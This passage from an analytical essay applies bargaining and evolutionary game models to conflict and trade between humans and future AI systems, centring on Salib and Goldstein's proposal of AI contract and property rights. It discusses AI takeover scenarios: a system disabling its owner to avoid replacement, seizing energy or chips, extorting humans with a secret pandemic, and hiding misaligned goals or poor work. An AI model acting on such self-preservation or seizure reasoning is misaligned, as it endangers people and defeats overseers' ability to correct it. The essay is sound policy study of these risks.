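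Cooperation can cause such a shift, for example if an AI system uses its share of a joint gain to become more capable. Fearon treats states' fear of this as a commitment problem, but he found little evidence that the fear explained the trade disputes where other scholars had seen it. Governments in those disputes seemed to be bargaining for better terms, with little fear of later military threats or economic extortion.

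### Holding out for better terms

In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers a different deal, and delay hurts both until one gives in. They then have to enforce the chosen deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each can cheat. If the states expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating is less attractive. But getting the preferred deal is also more valuable and a short delay matters less, so both hold out longer when bargaining.

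In the version where each state knows the other's costs, the average wait, if neither gives in at once, is

*D* / (*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)).

*D* is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal than from the other one, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no deal, and *r* is the yearly discount rate, which is low when states care about the future. In Fearon's example, *D* is 1, both costs are 5 and *r* is 0.1. The states take one year to agree on average, and the chance that they agree in the first year is about 63 percent. If *r* falls to 0.02, the average wait rises to five years and the chance of agreement in the first year drops to 18 percent.

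Scarcity shortens the wait for a deal if it mainly increases the losses from not having one, but lengthens it if it mainly widens the gap between the two possible deals. When the states don't know how much each other loses by waiting, the one that loses less holds out longer and gets the deal it prefers. An AI agent that loses little by waiting could therefore win good terms from a human who needs the chips today, unless the human can shut it down.

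Unequal terms are also harder to enforce between equally powerful parties, because the side with the worse deal has more to gain by cheating. Suppose the two sides in Salib and Goldstein's table split the 6000 from mutual restraint into 4500 and 1500. The side with 1500 will keep the peace only if its discount factor is at least 0.875, while the other side needs only 0.125.

The delay result depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If the parties can propose any division and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know each other's costs, models with many possible deals give conflicting answers. Fearon's evidence comes from negotiations between states over trade, arms and finance, where disagreement over terms was often at least as large an obstacle as fear of cheating. He warns that these cases are a biased sample, since states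 that expect cheating have little reason to negotiate seriously. An operator could prevent a standoff among its agents by setting a default division of the chips, but humans and AI systems bargaining over their long-term shares might have nobody to set one.

### When scarcity disarms attackers

In a typical evolutionary model, each agent has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. These models don't assume that players calculate. They fit a population of AI agents better than they fit humans dealing with AI systems, because an operator can copy successful agents and remove the rest.

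Requejo and Camacho (2013), in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, describe agents that have no memory and cannot recognise each other. Each agent holds one unit of a resource or none, and receives new units from the environment at a steady average rate. If an agent that holds a unit receives another, it splits into two agents with one unit each. Random deaths keep the population constant. Defectors also attack random agents to steal their units, which cooperators never do. A defector must hold a unit to attack, and loses it with probability *q* each time.

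The result depends on *q* and on how many attacks a defector with a unit makes in the average time an agent takes to receive a unit from the environment. If *q* is 0.5, cooperators die out when this number is below 7.58 and survive alongside defectors when it is higher. The number rises as the resource becomes scarcer, so enough scarcity lets cooperators survive. In a poor environment, few defectors have the unit they need to attack, and they also rob one another, whereas in a rich environment most of them can soon attack again. The threshold is roughly 1/*q*³, or about 2 if *q* is 0.8 and 125 if *q* is 0.2, so when attacks take little from the attacker, the resource must be far scarcer for cooperators to survive.

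This cooperation is modest, since the cooperators only refrain from stealing, which creates no joint gain, and they never take over the whole population. The result also depends on the population staying the same size. In earlier models by Requejo and Camacho, a smaller supply shrank the population without changing its mix of strategies.

A cluster with a fixed number of places for agents would meet the condition on population size. The mechanism would then apply if agents had to spend scarce chip time to interfere with one another, but not if one agent could cancel another's job with a single command that uses almost no chip time. An operator could bring its cluster closer to the model by deducting chip time from agents for actions that affect others.

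### When harsh conditions starve defectors

*Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run* (Smaldino, Schank and McElreath, 2013) models scarcity through a cost of living, the energy each agent must spend at every step. Agents move around a grid and earn energy by playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. They reproduce if they have enough energy and die if they run out. At first, a high cost of living helps defectors, because a cooperator that meets one loses energy it may need to survive. But defectors earn nothing from one another, so they starve once no cooperators are left nearby. Clustered cooperators earn enough from one another to survive, and they later spread into the empty space.

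Van Gelderen and Yorke-Smith rebuilt the model and ran it 120 times at each of four costs of living. When two cooperators met, each earned 3, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 5.

| Cost of living per step | Only defectors survived | Population collapsed | Both types survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 runs | 0 runs | 70 runs |
| 0.75 | 0 runs | 7 runs | 113 runs |
| 1.5 | 0 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
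| 2.25 | 0 runs | 120 runs | 0 runs |

Scarcity favoured cooperators only up to a point. Defectors drove them out only when staying alive required no resources, but when it required the most, everyone died.

The key assumption is that two defectors cannot earn enough from each other to survive. In Salib and Goldstein's table, two defectors get 1000 each, so the same effect would require a cost of living between 1000 and 3000 a round. Most AI agents face no such cost, because their owners pay for the chips whether or not the agents cooperate. Agents would face one if each had to pay for its own compute and stopped running when its money ran out.

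Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that high mortality can help cooperation spread, but only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. An operator could arrange this by keeping AI agents that work well together on the same team. Scheduling software that pairs agents at random would prevent these more frequent meetings.

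Related models give mixed results. In *Dying to cooperate* (2021), Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page found that only cooperative foragers survived the harshest environments in a stag hunt, though they were worse off in mild ones when they failed to coordinate. In Smaldino, Newson and colleagues' *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* (2013), people who help raise others' children became more common under harsher conditions, but groups could survive with fewer helpers if conditions varied from year to year.

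In the model in *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, a harsher environment can either encourage or deter cooperation. If the two players are similar, harshness encourages cooperation when cooperating requires a large sacrifice and deters it when the sacrifice is small. If they are very unequal, the pattern reverses. Humans and AI systems are likely to be unequal in many ways, so applying a result for similar agents to them could get the direction of the effect wrong.

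### When overuse changes the game

In the models so far, the agents' behaviour does not affect the supply of the resource. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, study a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can draw on and overuse depletes. When the stock is full, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as in Salib and Goldstein's table, in thousands. When it is empty, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting swap, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two tables.

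When the stock is full, defectors spread and deplete it. Once it falls below half, cooperating has the higher payoff and cooperators spread. The stock recovers when cooperators exceed a third of the population, because in this example each cooperator restores it at twice the rate that a defector depletes it. Once the stock passes the halfway mark, defecting has the higher payoff again, and the cycle repeats. The players don't need to remember their partners, because depletion of the stock removes the advantage of defecting, as retaliation does in a repeated game.

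With other payoffs, the swings can grow until the stock alternates between nearly full and nearly empty, or shrink until it settles at a middle level. The outcome depends heavily on how much more an agent earns by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too when the stock is low. In one example, that advantage is 0.25 and the swings grow. Under a formula derived by Weitz and colleagues, they would shrink if the advantage were above 0.75. An operator might create such an advantage by rewarding agents that hold back during a shortage even when others do not.

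Weitz and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that cooperation is the better choice when the stock is low. If defection is still the better choice when the stock is empty, the population ends up with no cooperators and no stock. The same happens if the game becomes a stag hunt, because no agent gains by being the first to cooperate. If it becomes a game of chicken, a mixture of cooperators and defectors survives, but the stock may still run out.

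The model fits compute poorly because chips do not grow back when agents use fewer of them. It fits better where restraint restores the supply, as when an operator refills a shared budget only if its agents have spent it carefully. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (2020), Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay extend the approach to resources that grow by themselves, decay or have tipping points. They find that the result also depends on how quickly behaviour changes compared with the resource.

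Whether a shared resource lasts also depends on how agents learn. *The madness of people* (2023) examines conditions under which agents that imitate successful neighbours always end up defecting and destroying the resource. Agents that choose for themselves but make some mistakes can avoid this. The resource collapses if they choose almost at random, settles at a lasting level if they choose somewhat better, and goes through cycles if they choose better still. It collapses again if they almost always pick the option with the highest immediate payoff. More capable agents might therefore manage a shared resource worse than less capable ones if they respond only to immediate payoffs. An operator that keeps replacing its worst-performing agents with copies of its best ones also creates a kind of imitation, however well each agent reasons.

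## Contracts, legal rights and promises between humans and AIs

Courts, like the threat of retaliation, can make parties keep a deal. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and their interests often differ from their customers'. The argument, like the payoff table in the first section, is about future AI systems of roughly human-level ability, whether or not they are conscious.

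### An AI system as property

Suppose an AI system's goals overlap by 40 percent with those of the company that owns it, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The company gains by switching, and the police and courts would help the company if the old system resisted. The old system therefore has a reason to disable the company first, along with anyone likely to take the company's side. The company gets the whole benefit of the switch, but the rest of humanity shares the risk of retaliation, so the company may switch even if the danger to everyone outweighs its own gain.

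Threats of punishment do not resolve this prisoner's dilemma, because an AI system that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose from a fine. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the law has to offer it something of value instead.

### A right not to be deleted

The simplest offer to an AI system is a right not to be deleted or retrained without good reason. A company that granted this right could still make the system work on the company's tasks all day. In the payoff table for this case, humans choose between exploiting AI systems and leaving them alone, while AI systems choose between attacking and obeying.

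| | Humans exploit | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1000 each | AI systems 5000, humans 0 |
| AI systems obey | AI systems 1500, humans 3500 | 3000 each |

When humans exploit AI systems, the systems get 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so they obey. Humans get 3500 by exploiting obedient systems and 3000 by leaving them alone, so they exploit them. Neither side gains by changing its choice, and there is no war. But this peace requires humans to keep exploiting AI systems. If humans left the systems alone, the systems would get 5000 by attacking and only 3000 by obeying.

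The right transfers to AI systems 1500 of the 5000 that humans would get from an unopposed attack. The transfer must be more than 1000, or AI systems would rather attack, and it must leave humans with more than 3000, or they would rather leave the systems alone, so any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works. But if an unopposed attack yields only 3999, a transfer of more than 1000 leaves humans with less than 2999, so no transfer works. The right can keep the peace only if an unopposed attack yields more than 4000, and nobody knows the real payoffs well enough to rely on that.

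The failure is more gradual than Salib and Goldstein's analysis suggests, because they consider only equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. If the payoff from a one-sided attack is 3999 and the transfer is 1001, there is an equilibrium in which AI systems attack about 0.2 percent of the time. If the payoff is 3500, even the best transfer only lowers the chance of an attack to about a third, which is still dangerous but better than certain war.

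The right is also hard to make credible, because humans who abolish it and attack an obedient system get 5000 instead of 3500. They gain the 1500 that the right transferred, so a more generous right is more tempting to abolish. If AI systems think humans will respect the right with probability *k*, obeying is worth 1500*k* to them and attacking is worth 1000, so obeying is better only if *k* is above two thirds. Even with a transfer close to 2000, *k* has to be above one half. Such confidence is harder to justify if power is expected to shift, because humans who fear growing weaker have a reason to abolish the right while they still can.

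### Contracts for small trades

Unlike a right not to be deleted, which divides up what already exists, a trade can leave both sides better off. Salib and Goldstein consider a buyer who values some goods more than the seller does, and compare what happens with and without a contract that a court will enforce.

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 each | 3 each |
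| Only one keeps it | cheat 5, other side 0 | 2 each |
| Neither keeps it | 1 each | 1 each |

Without enforcement, a trade is another prisoner's dilemma. The buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, and the seller does best by taking the money and not delivering, so they do not trade. With enforcement, whoever cheats has to pay damages and legal costs. Each side then does better by keeping the deal, which yields 3 instead of 2 if the other side also keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side cheats.

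This can work even if courts miss some breaches. If a cheat has to pay with probability *e*, cheating an honest partner is worth 2*e* + 5(1 − *e*), which is less than 3 when *e* is above two thirds. Courts might find it difficult to catch and correct that large a share of breaches if an AI system can hide poor work.

Humans and AI systems cannot prevent conflict by signing a contract not to attack each other. If AI systems broke it and won, no court would be left to award damages, and perhaps no humans would be left to claim them. Ordinary trades are small enough to enforce. For example, an AI system could repeatedly design vaccines in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Through such trades, each side would gradually get what it might otherwise try to take by force.

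Contract rights are worth little on their own, because at present an AI system's owner can forbid a trade, take the proceeds or threaten to delete the system. AI systems would therefore also need the right to keep what they earn and to sue people who damage them. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the danger of insecure property with the Portuguese Inquisition, which took everything from merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders could not recover their money from a merchant in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants.

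### How trade could outweigh an attack

A single trade gives each side 3, less than the 5,000 from an attack. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than from an attack.

This count values a gain in the distant future the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting generally just means more trades are needed, but this is true only if the discount factor is high enough. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the same series is worth only 3000.

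That figure is easier to reach if trades are frequent. A party that values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's needs only 86 trades a year to prefer peace. A party that thinks the relationship has an even chance of ending each year needs about 1,155. Peace through trade therefore requires frequent trades and some confidence that they will continue.

When trade is worth more than an attack, contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If all future trade is worth *V* to each side, trading is the better choice only if the probability that the other side will also trade is above 1000/(*V* − 4000). If *V* is 5001, each side must be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. The required probability falls to 50 percent if *V* is 6000 and to about 17 percent if it is 10,000.

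The appendix to the article works through a game of three rounds with smaller numbers. An unopposed attack yields 10, mutual attack yields 2 each, and every contract both sides keep yields 4 each. Keeping all three contracts gives each side 12. If both break the first contract, they get 1 each, and later trade can raise each side's total only to 9, which is less than the 10 from an unopposed attack, so both end up attacking.

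Salib and Goldstein argue that the two sides will cooperate in this game because cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or attack. With these numbers, however, cooperating and attacking are each worth 6 on average to such a player, so neither is better. A fourth round would make cooperation the better choice.

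The appendix's result also depends on how it counts an attacker's earlier gains. An attacker in the third round gets a total of 10, whatever it earned before. If it could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, it would finish with 18 instead of the 12 it would get by trading in all three, and cooperation would unravel from the last round backwards. The main argument avoids this problem by assuming that the game has no fixed last round. An attacker would then do worse than by trading even if it kept its earlier gains, provided that future trade is always worth more than an attack.

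Research on people gives some support to the idea that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, though some of that link may exist because peaceful countries trade more. These findings may not apply to AI systems, because they all come from people, who need one another's labour and cannot copy themselves.

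### What scarcity and unequal bargaining power do to the trades

Whether trade can keep the peace depends on the payoff of a one-sided attack and each side's gain from a typical trade. Scarcity can change both. Suppose an AI system values an hour on a chip at 8 and the chip's owner values it at 2. A sale at a price of 5 gives each side a gain of 3. If demand from other customers raises the hour's value to the owner to 7, the total gain falls from 6 to 1, or 0.5 each. A shortage can thus weaken the incentive to keep the peace even if the payoff of an attack stays the same. It strengthens that incentive if it raises the AI system's valuation more than the owner's.

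| Case | Payoff of a one-sided attack | Gain per trade | Trades needed, without discounting | δ must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5000 | 3 | 1,667 | 0.9994 |
| Shortage doubles every payoff | 10,000 | 6 | 1,667 | 0.9994 |
| Shortage makes seizing chips more valuable | 9000 | 3 | 3,001 | 0.9997 |
| Shortage shrinks the gain from trade | 5000 | 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9999 |
| AI system gets one sixth of the gain | 5000 | 1 | 5,001 | 0.9998 |
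| AI system needs humans to run its power supply | 2500 | 3 | 834 | 0.9988 |

Unequal starting resources affect how the two sides divide the gain from trade. Humans own all the computers at first, so they could charge an AI system a high price for computing time. If humans take 5 of the 6 units of gain from each trade, they need only 1,001 trades to prefer peace, but the AI system needs 5,001. Driving a hard bargain would therefore prolong the period in which the AI system has a reason to attack. Competition among chip owners would reduce this danger by lowering the price.

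The last case needs the fewest trades because an AI system that relies on humans for electricity gains less from defeating them. With a payoff of 2500 for a one-sided attack, the game is already a stag hunt before any trade.

### Taxes and confiscation

Humans could also take AI systems' savings without attacking them, for example by passing a law or imposing a very high tax. The tables leave out this option, which becomes more tempting as the savings grow. Suppose δ is 0.9995 from one trade to the next, so all future trade is always worth about 6,000 to humans. If an AI system saves its whole gain from every trade, its savings pass 6,000 after about 2,000 trades. Humans would then gain more by confiscating the savings than they would lose if the system never traded with them again.

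The article's reply is that people without a vote often have secure property. Foreign companies and immigrants who are not citizens can enforce contracts in American courts, and few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. But foreign companies can usually leave, and many have a home government that will protest on their behalf. An AI system might have neither protection. It could keep less money at risk by spending its earnings as it received them, though it would then have less to lose from a fine.

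For this reason, some might also want to give AI systems political rights. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position, although Goldstein's paper on war suggests a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. A vote may mainly let one group take money from another, in which case it has the same credibility problem as the right not to be deleted.

### Rights that make AI systems stronger

An AI system with its own money could buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein respond that moderately powerful AI systems without rights would almost certainly fight humans anyway, so the worst that rights can do is delay the conflict. The delay is harmful only if the system uses the time to become so strong that it no longer fears a war and no longer gains from trade.

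The strength of this reply depends on what would happen without rights. Suppose lasting peace with trade is worth 6000 to humans, and they get nothing if AI systems grow too strong and attack. If the alternative is an immediate war worth 1000 to humans, granting rights is better as long as peace has more than a one-in-six chance of lasting. If humans could instead secure 3000 by agreeing not to build such systems, the chance would have to be above one half. The article accepts that a ban might be wise if it were feasible, but considers what to do if it is not.

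Rights would also make AI systems easier to regulate, because regulators could punish a system by taking its property. Salib and Goldstein propose forbidding AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. Regulators could also require the systems to record how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped a system escape control, since the violation might do no immediate harm.

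Such fines would have to be large. If breaking a rule is worth 100 to an AI system and regulators catch one violation in four, the fine has to be more than 400. A system that owns less than 400 cannot pay it, so the fine deters it less. Wealth therefore makes AI systems both easier to punish and more capable. A temporary ban on trading could deter a poor system if it expected to gain from future trades.

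The article argues against giving AI systems certain rights at all. A right to copy themselves could let AI systems quickly outnumber humans, and a right to privacy would make it harder to judge what the systems can do. Either right could upset the balance that keeps trade more attractive than war.

Another proposal would use scarcity as a deterrent. Humans could build a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this could greatly harm AI systems but set people back only modestly, since people mostly use ordinary chips. In the tables, it would lower the payoff of a one-sided attack. But the mechanism could also go off by accident, and it would give AI systems a reason to disable it before doing anything else.

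Contract rights would also let AI systems trade with one another. That could give them a reason to avoid conflict among themselves, but it would not protect humans if AI systems came to prefer one another as trading partners.

### When to grant the rights

Contract rights for AI systems may require new law even if they benefit both sides. Neighbours in small communities often settle disputes by informal rules because they meet repeatedly and care about their reputations, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that such rules would work in a large economy where most parties are strangers. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract against the written law, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete model a bank account. Legal change is also slow, so it may come too late if it begins only after dangerous systems exist.

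They would grant the rights early, as soon as AI systems can benefit from using them. Humans can take everything a weak AI system produces, so paying it would be a sacrifice that shows they intend to trade rather than attack. In a stag hunt, such a signal can lead to peace even if it doesn't change the payoffs.

Current AI systems may not be ready to make contracts. Salib and Goldstein cite a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order. Most American states protect children from bad bargains by letting them cancel their contracts. A similar rule could protect AI systems, but people would be less willing to trade with a system that could cancel a deal.

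One objection to granting AI systems rights early is that humans might be unable to withdraw them later. According to the article, humans would probably unite to withdraw them if AI systems attempted something frightening. But this makes the rights less credible. If one AI system's attack could lead humans to take every AI system's property, even a peaceful system has to allow for losing everything because of another system's actions. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 between one trade and the next, the discount factor cannot be above 0.999, which is too low for trade to be worth more than an attack in the original example. The rights would be more credible if humans withdrew them only from the systems responsible, but humans would have to be able to identify those systems.

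### Promises without new laws

A company can make promises to its AI systems without new laws. It could promise, for example, to keep a retired model's file, or to give a model money or computing time for admitting that its goals differ from the company's. But the company would be free to break these promises, because an AI system cannot sue. The value of such a promise depends on whom it binds, what the AI system can check and what happens if someone breaks it.

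Scarcity affects some of a company's promises to an AI model more than others. Storing the model's file takes little space and leaves the company's chips free for other work, so the company gains little by deleting the file, even in a severe shortage. Running the model takes chips away from customers, so a promise to keep it running becomes more expensive when chips are scarce. A promise to store a model is therefore easier to believe than a promise to run it, but it is worth less to a model whose goals require it to act.

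Who bears the cost of a shortage depends on the form of payment. If chip time costs $2 an hour, a company's promise to pay an AI system $1,000 is worth the same as a promise of 500 chip-hours. If the price then rises to $4, the $1,000 buys only 250 hours, and the AI system bears the loss. Keeping a promise of 500 hours would now cost the company $2,000, which gives it more reason to back out. The company could avoid that temptation by buying the hours in advance.

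A promise from a company may not bind anyone else. A government could order the company to delete a model, and a new owner might not honour the old owner's word. The company could give the money or the model's file to an independent trustee, with instructions to use it for the model's benefit. The company could then break its promise only with the trustee's help, though the model would still have to trust the trustee.

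An AI system has difficulty checking whether a company has kept a promise to it, because it usually has only the information its developer provides. If a company promises to keep a model's file, the model can learn that the promise was kept if it is restarted years later, but it can never learn that the file was deleted. Later models might learn of the deletion from public records, but that gives the company a reason to keep its promise only if it expects to need deals with those models.

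To get a misaligned AI system to reveal its goals, a company has to offer it more than it expects to gain by hiding them, so these deals cost least while AI systems are weak. Suppose a weak system has a 1 percent chance of eventually carrying out a successful attack worth 5000 to it, and gets nothing if it fails. Staying hidden is then worth 50. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company will keep its promise, any payment above about 83 is enough to make it reveal its goals. If its chance of success rises to 20 percent, staying hidden is worth 1000, and the payment has to be above about 1667.

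The company also has to avoid paying for false confessions. A model with no hidden goals could invent some to collect the reward, so the company would need to pay only for evidence it could check, such as a security flaw the model had planned to use.

Testing can also make offers less credible. Developers often put models in invented situations to see how they behave, and a model may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. If it thinks only one offer in ten is real, and that the company would certainly honour a real one, an offer of 1000 is worth 100 to it. That is still enough for the weak system in the example, but not for the stronger one. A company could make its offers more credible by never making false ones in tests, or by marking real offers with a special phrase that it promised not to use elsewhere. The phrase would work only if the model believed that nobody else could use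 it and that the company had never misused it.

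## Whether trade with humans survives a large gap in power

Peace through trade depends on each side being able to help or hurt the other. An AI system that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing, and had no use for their work or property, would gain nothing by bargaining with them, even with contract rights. For this reason, Goldstein's paper on war and his article with Salib limit their models to AI systems of moderate power.

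### Low, moderate and high power

Salib and Goldstein call an AI system low-power if humans can reliably control it, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power systems have very roughly human-level abilities. They have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in an all-out fight.

Even a system far more capable than humans may count as moderate-power if it would still lose a lot by fighting. To attack with almost no losses, it would need weapons that take few resources to make, leave the world's resources intact and defeat humans before they can destroy those resources. Humans could keep an attack risky even with an off-switch that works only some of the time.

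In the bargaining model, humans' position weakens as the gap in power grows. If an AI system would win a fight with probability 0.99 and the fight would destroy 1 percent of the stock, humans can get at most about 2 percent of the stock from a deal. If the system would win with probability 0.999 and the fight would destroy 0.1 percent, humans can get at most 0.2 percent. A share this small may not be enough for humans to live on.

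### How a stronger party gains by trading

An AI system that is better than humans at every task can still gain by hiring them, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less value to make that good than others would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it.

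Suppose an AI system is short of chips and can use each one either for research or to control a robot that repairs servers.

| | Research per hour | Repairs per hour | Research given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, using one chip | 100 units | 10 | 10 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 1 | 1 unit |

In one chip-hour, the AI system could do either ten repairs or 100 units of research. If it does the research and pays a person 4 units per repair, perhaps in the form of a vaccine design, it gives up 40 units and ends up 60 units better off than if it had done the repairs itself. The person gets 40 units for ten hours of work that could otherwise have produced only 10. Any price between 1 and 10 units per repair benefits both.

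If the AI system becomes ten times better at research but no better at repairs, doing a repair itself means giving up 100 units of research, so it would pay a person more to do it. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that trade can become more valuable as AI systems grow stronger. But if the system also becomes ten times better at repairs, an hour of human work saves it a hundredth of a chip-hour instead of a tenth. The most it would pay a person, measured in chip time, falls as it gets better at that person's job.

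High wages therefore require some valuable task at which AI systems improve slowly. Salib and Goldstein suggest delicate manual work, tasks with little training data, and work that AI systems might prefer humans to do. They expect AI systems to eventually become more efficient than humans at everything.

### Trading compared with taking

Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land, energy or chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued alongside Nate Soares that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). In his example, two countries both save labour by trading hot dogs and buns, although one is better at making both. This assumes that the workers in both countries continue to exist. Horses still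 went to glue factories after cars arrived, because their work was not always worth the hay they ate. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that the principle determines who should do which task, but that the resulting wage may not be enough to live on.

In the server example, a person's work can be worth less to the AI system than the resources that keep the person alive. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body needs 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If a chip and its cooling use 1 kilowatt, that energy would run the chip for 2.4 hours. The person makes eight repairs in an eight-hour day, which saves the system 0.8 chip-hours. If electricity limits how many chips the system can run, keeping the person alive uses energy that could provide three times as much compute as the person's work saves. The real gap would be wider, because crops capture much less of the sunlight that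 falls on a field than solar panels would.

Suppose the person owns this energy supply and charges 4 units of research per repair. The table gives the AI system's daily gain in chip-hours.

| What the AI system does | Electricity is scarce | Only chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 | 0 |
| Hires the person | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Takes the person's energy | 2.4, minus the cost of seizing it | 0, minus the cost of seizing it |

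When electricity is scarce, the AI system does better by taking the energy unless seizing it uses up more than 1.92 chip-hours a day. When only chips are scarce, it has no use for extra electricity and does better by hiring the person. Salib and Goldstein draw the same distinction. They accept that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark", but add that a powerful system might end the shortage by developing fusion reactors.

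That would help only while chips remained the bottleneck. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI systems can do everything humans do with fewer physical resources, the resources that keep a person alive would produce more if used for AI labour. Over a few years, an AI system could use land, energy and materials to make more chips. Humans are safer if the system is limited by something it cannot get more of by taking the resources humans need.

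In a chip shortage, humans can still work without AI chips, but an older AI model needs the same chips as its stronger successor. If the older model can do only 50 units of research or 5 repairs per chip-hour, the stronger system loses output whenever it gives the older one a chip. Comparative advantage can therefore give a strong AI system a reason to hire humans but not older AI systems. The shortage also gives the strong system more reason to seize any chips that humans own, though it could do so and still hire the people who maintain them.

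### How much taking would cost

Matthew Barnett expects most strong AI systems to find trade a better way to get what they want than conquest. In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024), he argues that a highly skilled system could earn high wages and buy what it wants. A plan to take over the world could fail, and others are more likely to discover it if it needs many allies. War also destroys resources. Even a system that wanted only paperclips could work for money and buy them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett adds that if such a system had roughly human-level abilities, it would risk deactivation by resorting to theft or violence, and once deactivated it could obtain no more paperclips.

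Steven Byrnes, replying to that essay, describes an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. If it loses everything when caught and otherwise keeps the doubled wealth, the gamble leaves it with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. Fearon's bargaining model suggests that the two sides should find a deal that avoids the damage. But Byrnes points out that humans would then be paying extortion, and the same system or another could soon demand more. A system that could carry out the attack in secret might also be unable to threaten it openly.

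Yudkowsky disputes the claim that AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In his example, a much stronger AI system could surround the Sun with solar collectors, and leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 0.000000045 percent. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault can easily afford but has no reason to pay.

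By the same figure, losing more than one part in 2.2 billion of its income would be enough to deter such a system from seizing Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires that the system lose practically nothing by seizing it. The danger could be greater earlier, when an AI system can reach only Earth's resources and humans use a large share of them.

An AI system might also be content with few resources. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's system escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Commercial pressure would therefore favour systems that keep looking for ways to achieve more. But as long as its machines need humans to run them, even a very ambitious system gains less from an attack that ends its dealings with humans.

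### The comparison with ants

A common objection to trade with powerful AI systems is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that this is because humans cannot communicate with ants, even though ants could do useful work. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if the food were sugar. Grace estimates that for about $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. Ants could also clean inside pipes, where people cannot reach. But people cannot tell ants what work to do or what the payment would be, and ants may not remember a promise for five minutes.

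AI systems can communicate with humans, so this obstacle would not prevent trade between them. Grace adds that even an unskilled party can offer to get out of the way. In Grace's example, people would gladly put out a plate of honey if all the ants agreed to leave the house. That offer is worth something only if driving the ants out is more trouble than supplying the honey, so its value again depends on how hard it is to use force.

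The comparison is less reassuring about the value of human work, because ants can do things that humans cannot, and Grace accepts that humans may eventually have no such abilities to offer AI systems. Humans would then be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to people. Her argument shows that a very weak party can still be worth trading with, but not that humans always will be.

### Whether law among AI systems would protect humans

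Humans might keep their property even if their work became worthless. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares humans to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need laws that protect their savings. If AI systems settled disputes among themselves under the same laws that protected human property, humans could live on the income from what they owned.

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why AI systems might keep such a law. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Similarly, AI systems that robbed humans would have to wonder which of them would be robbed next. Barnett adds that AI systems also become obsolete, so they have a reason to oppose robbing those who are obsolete.

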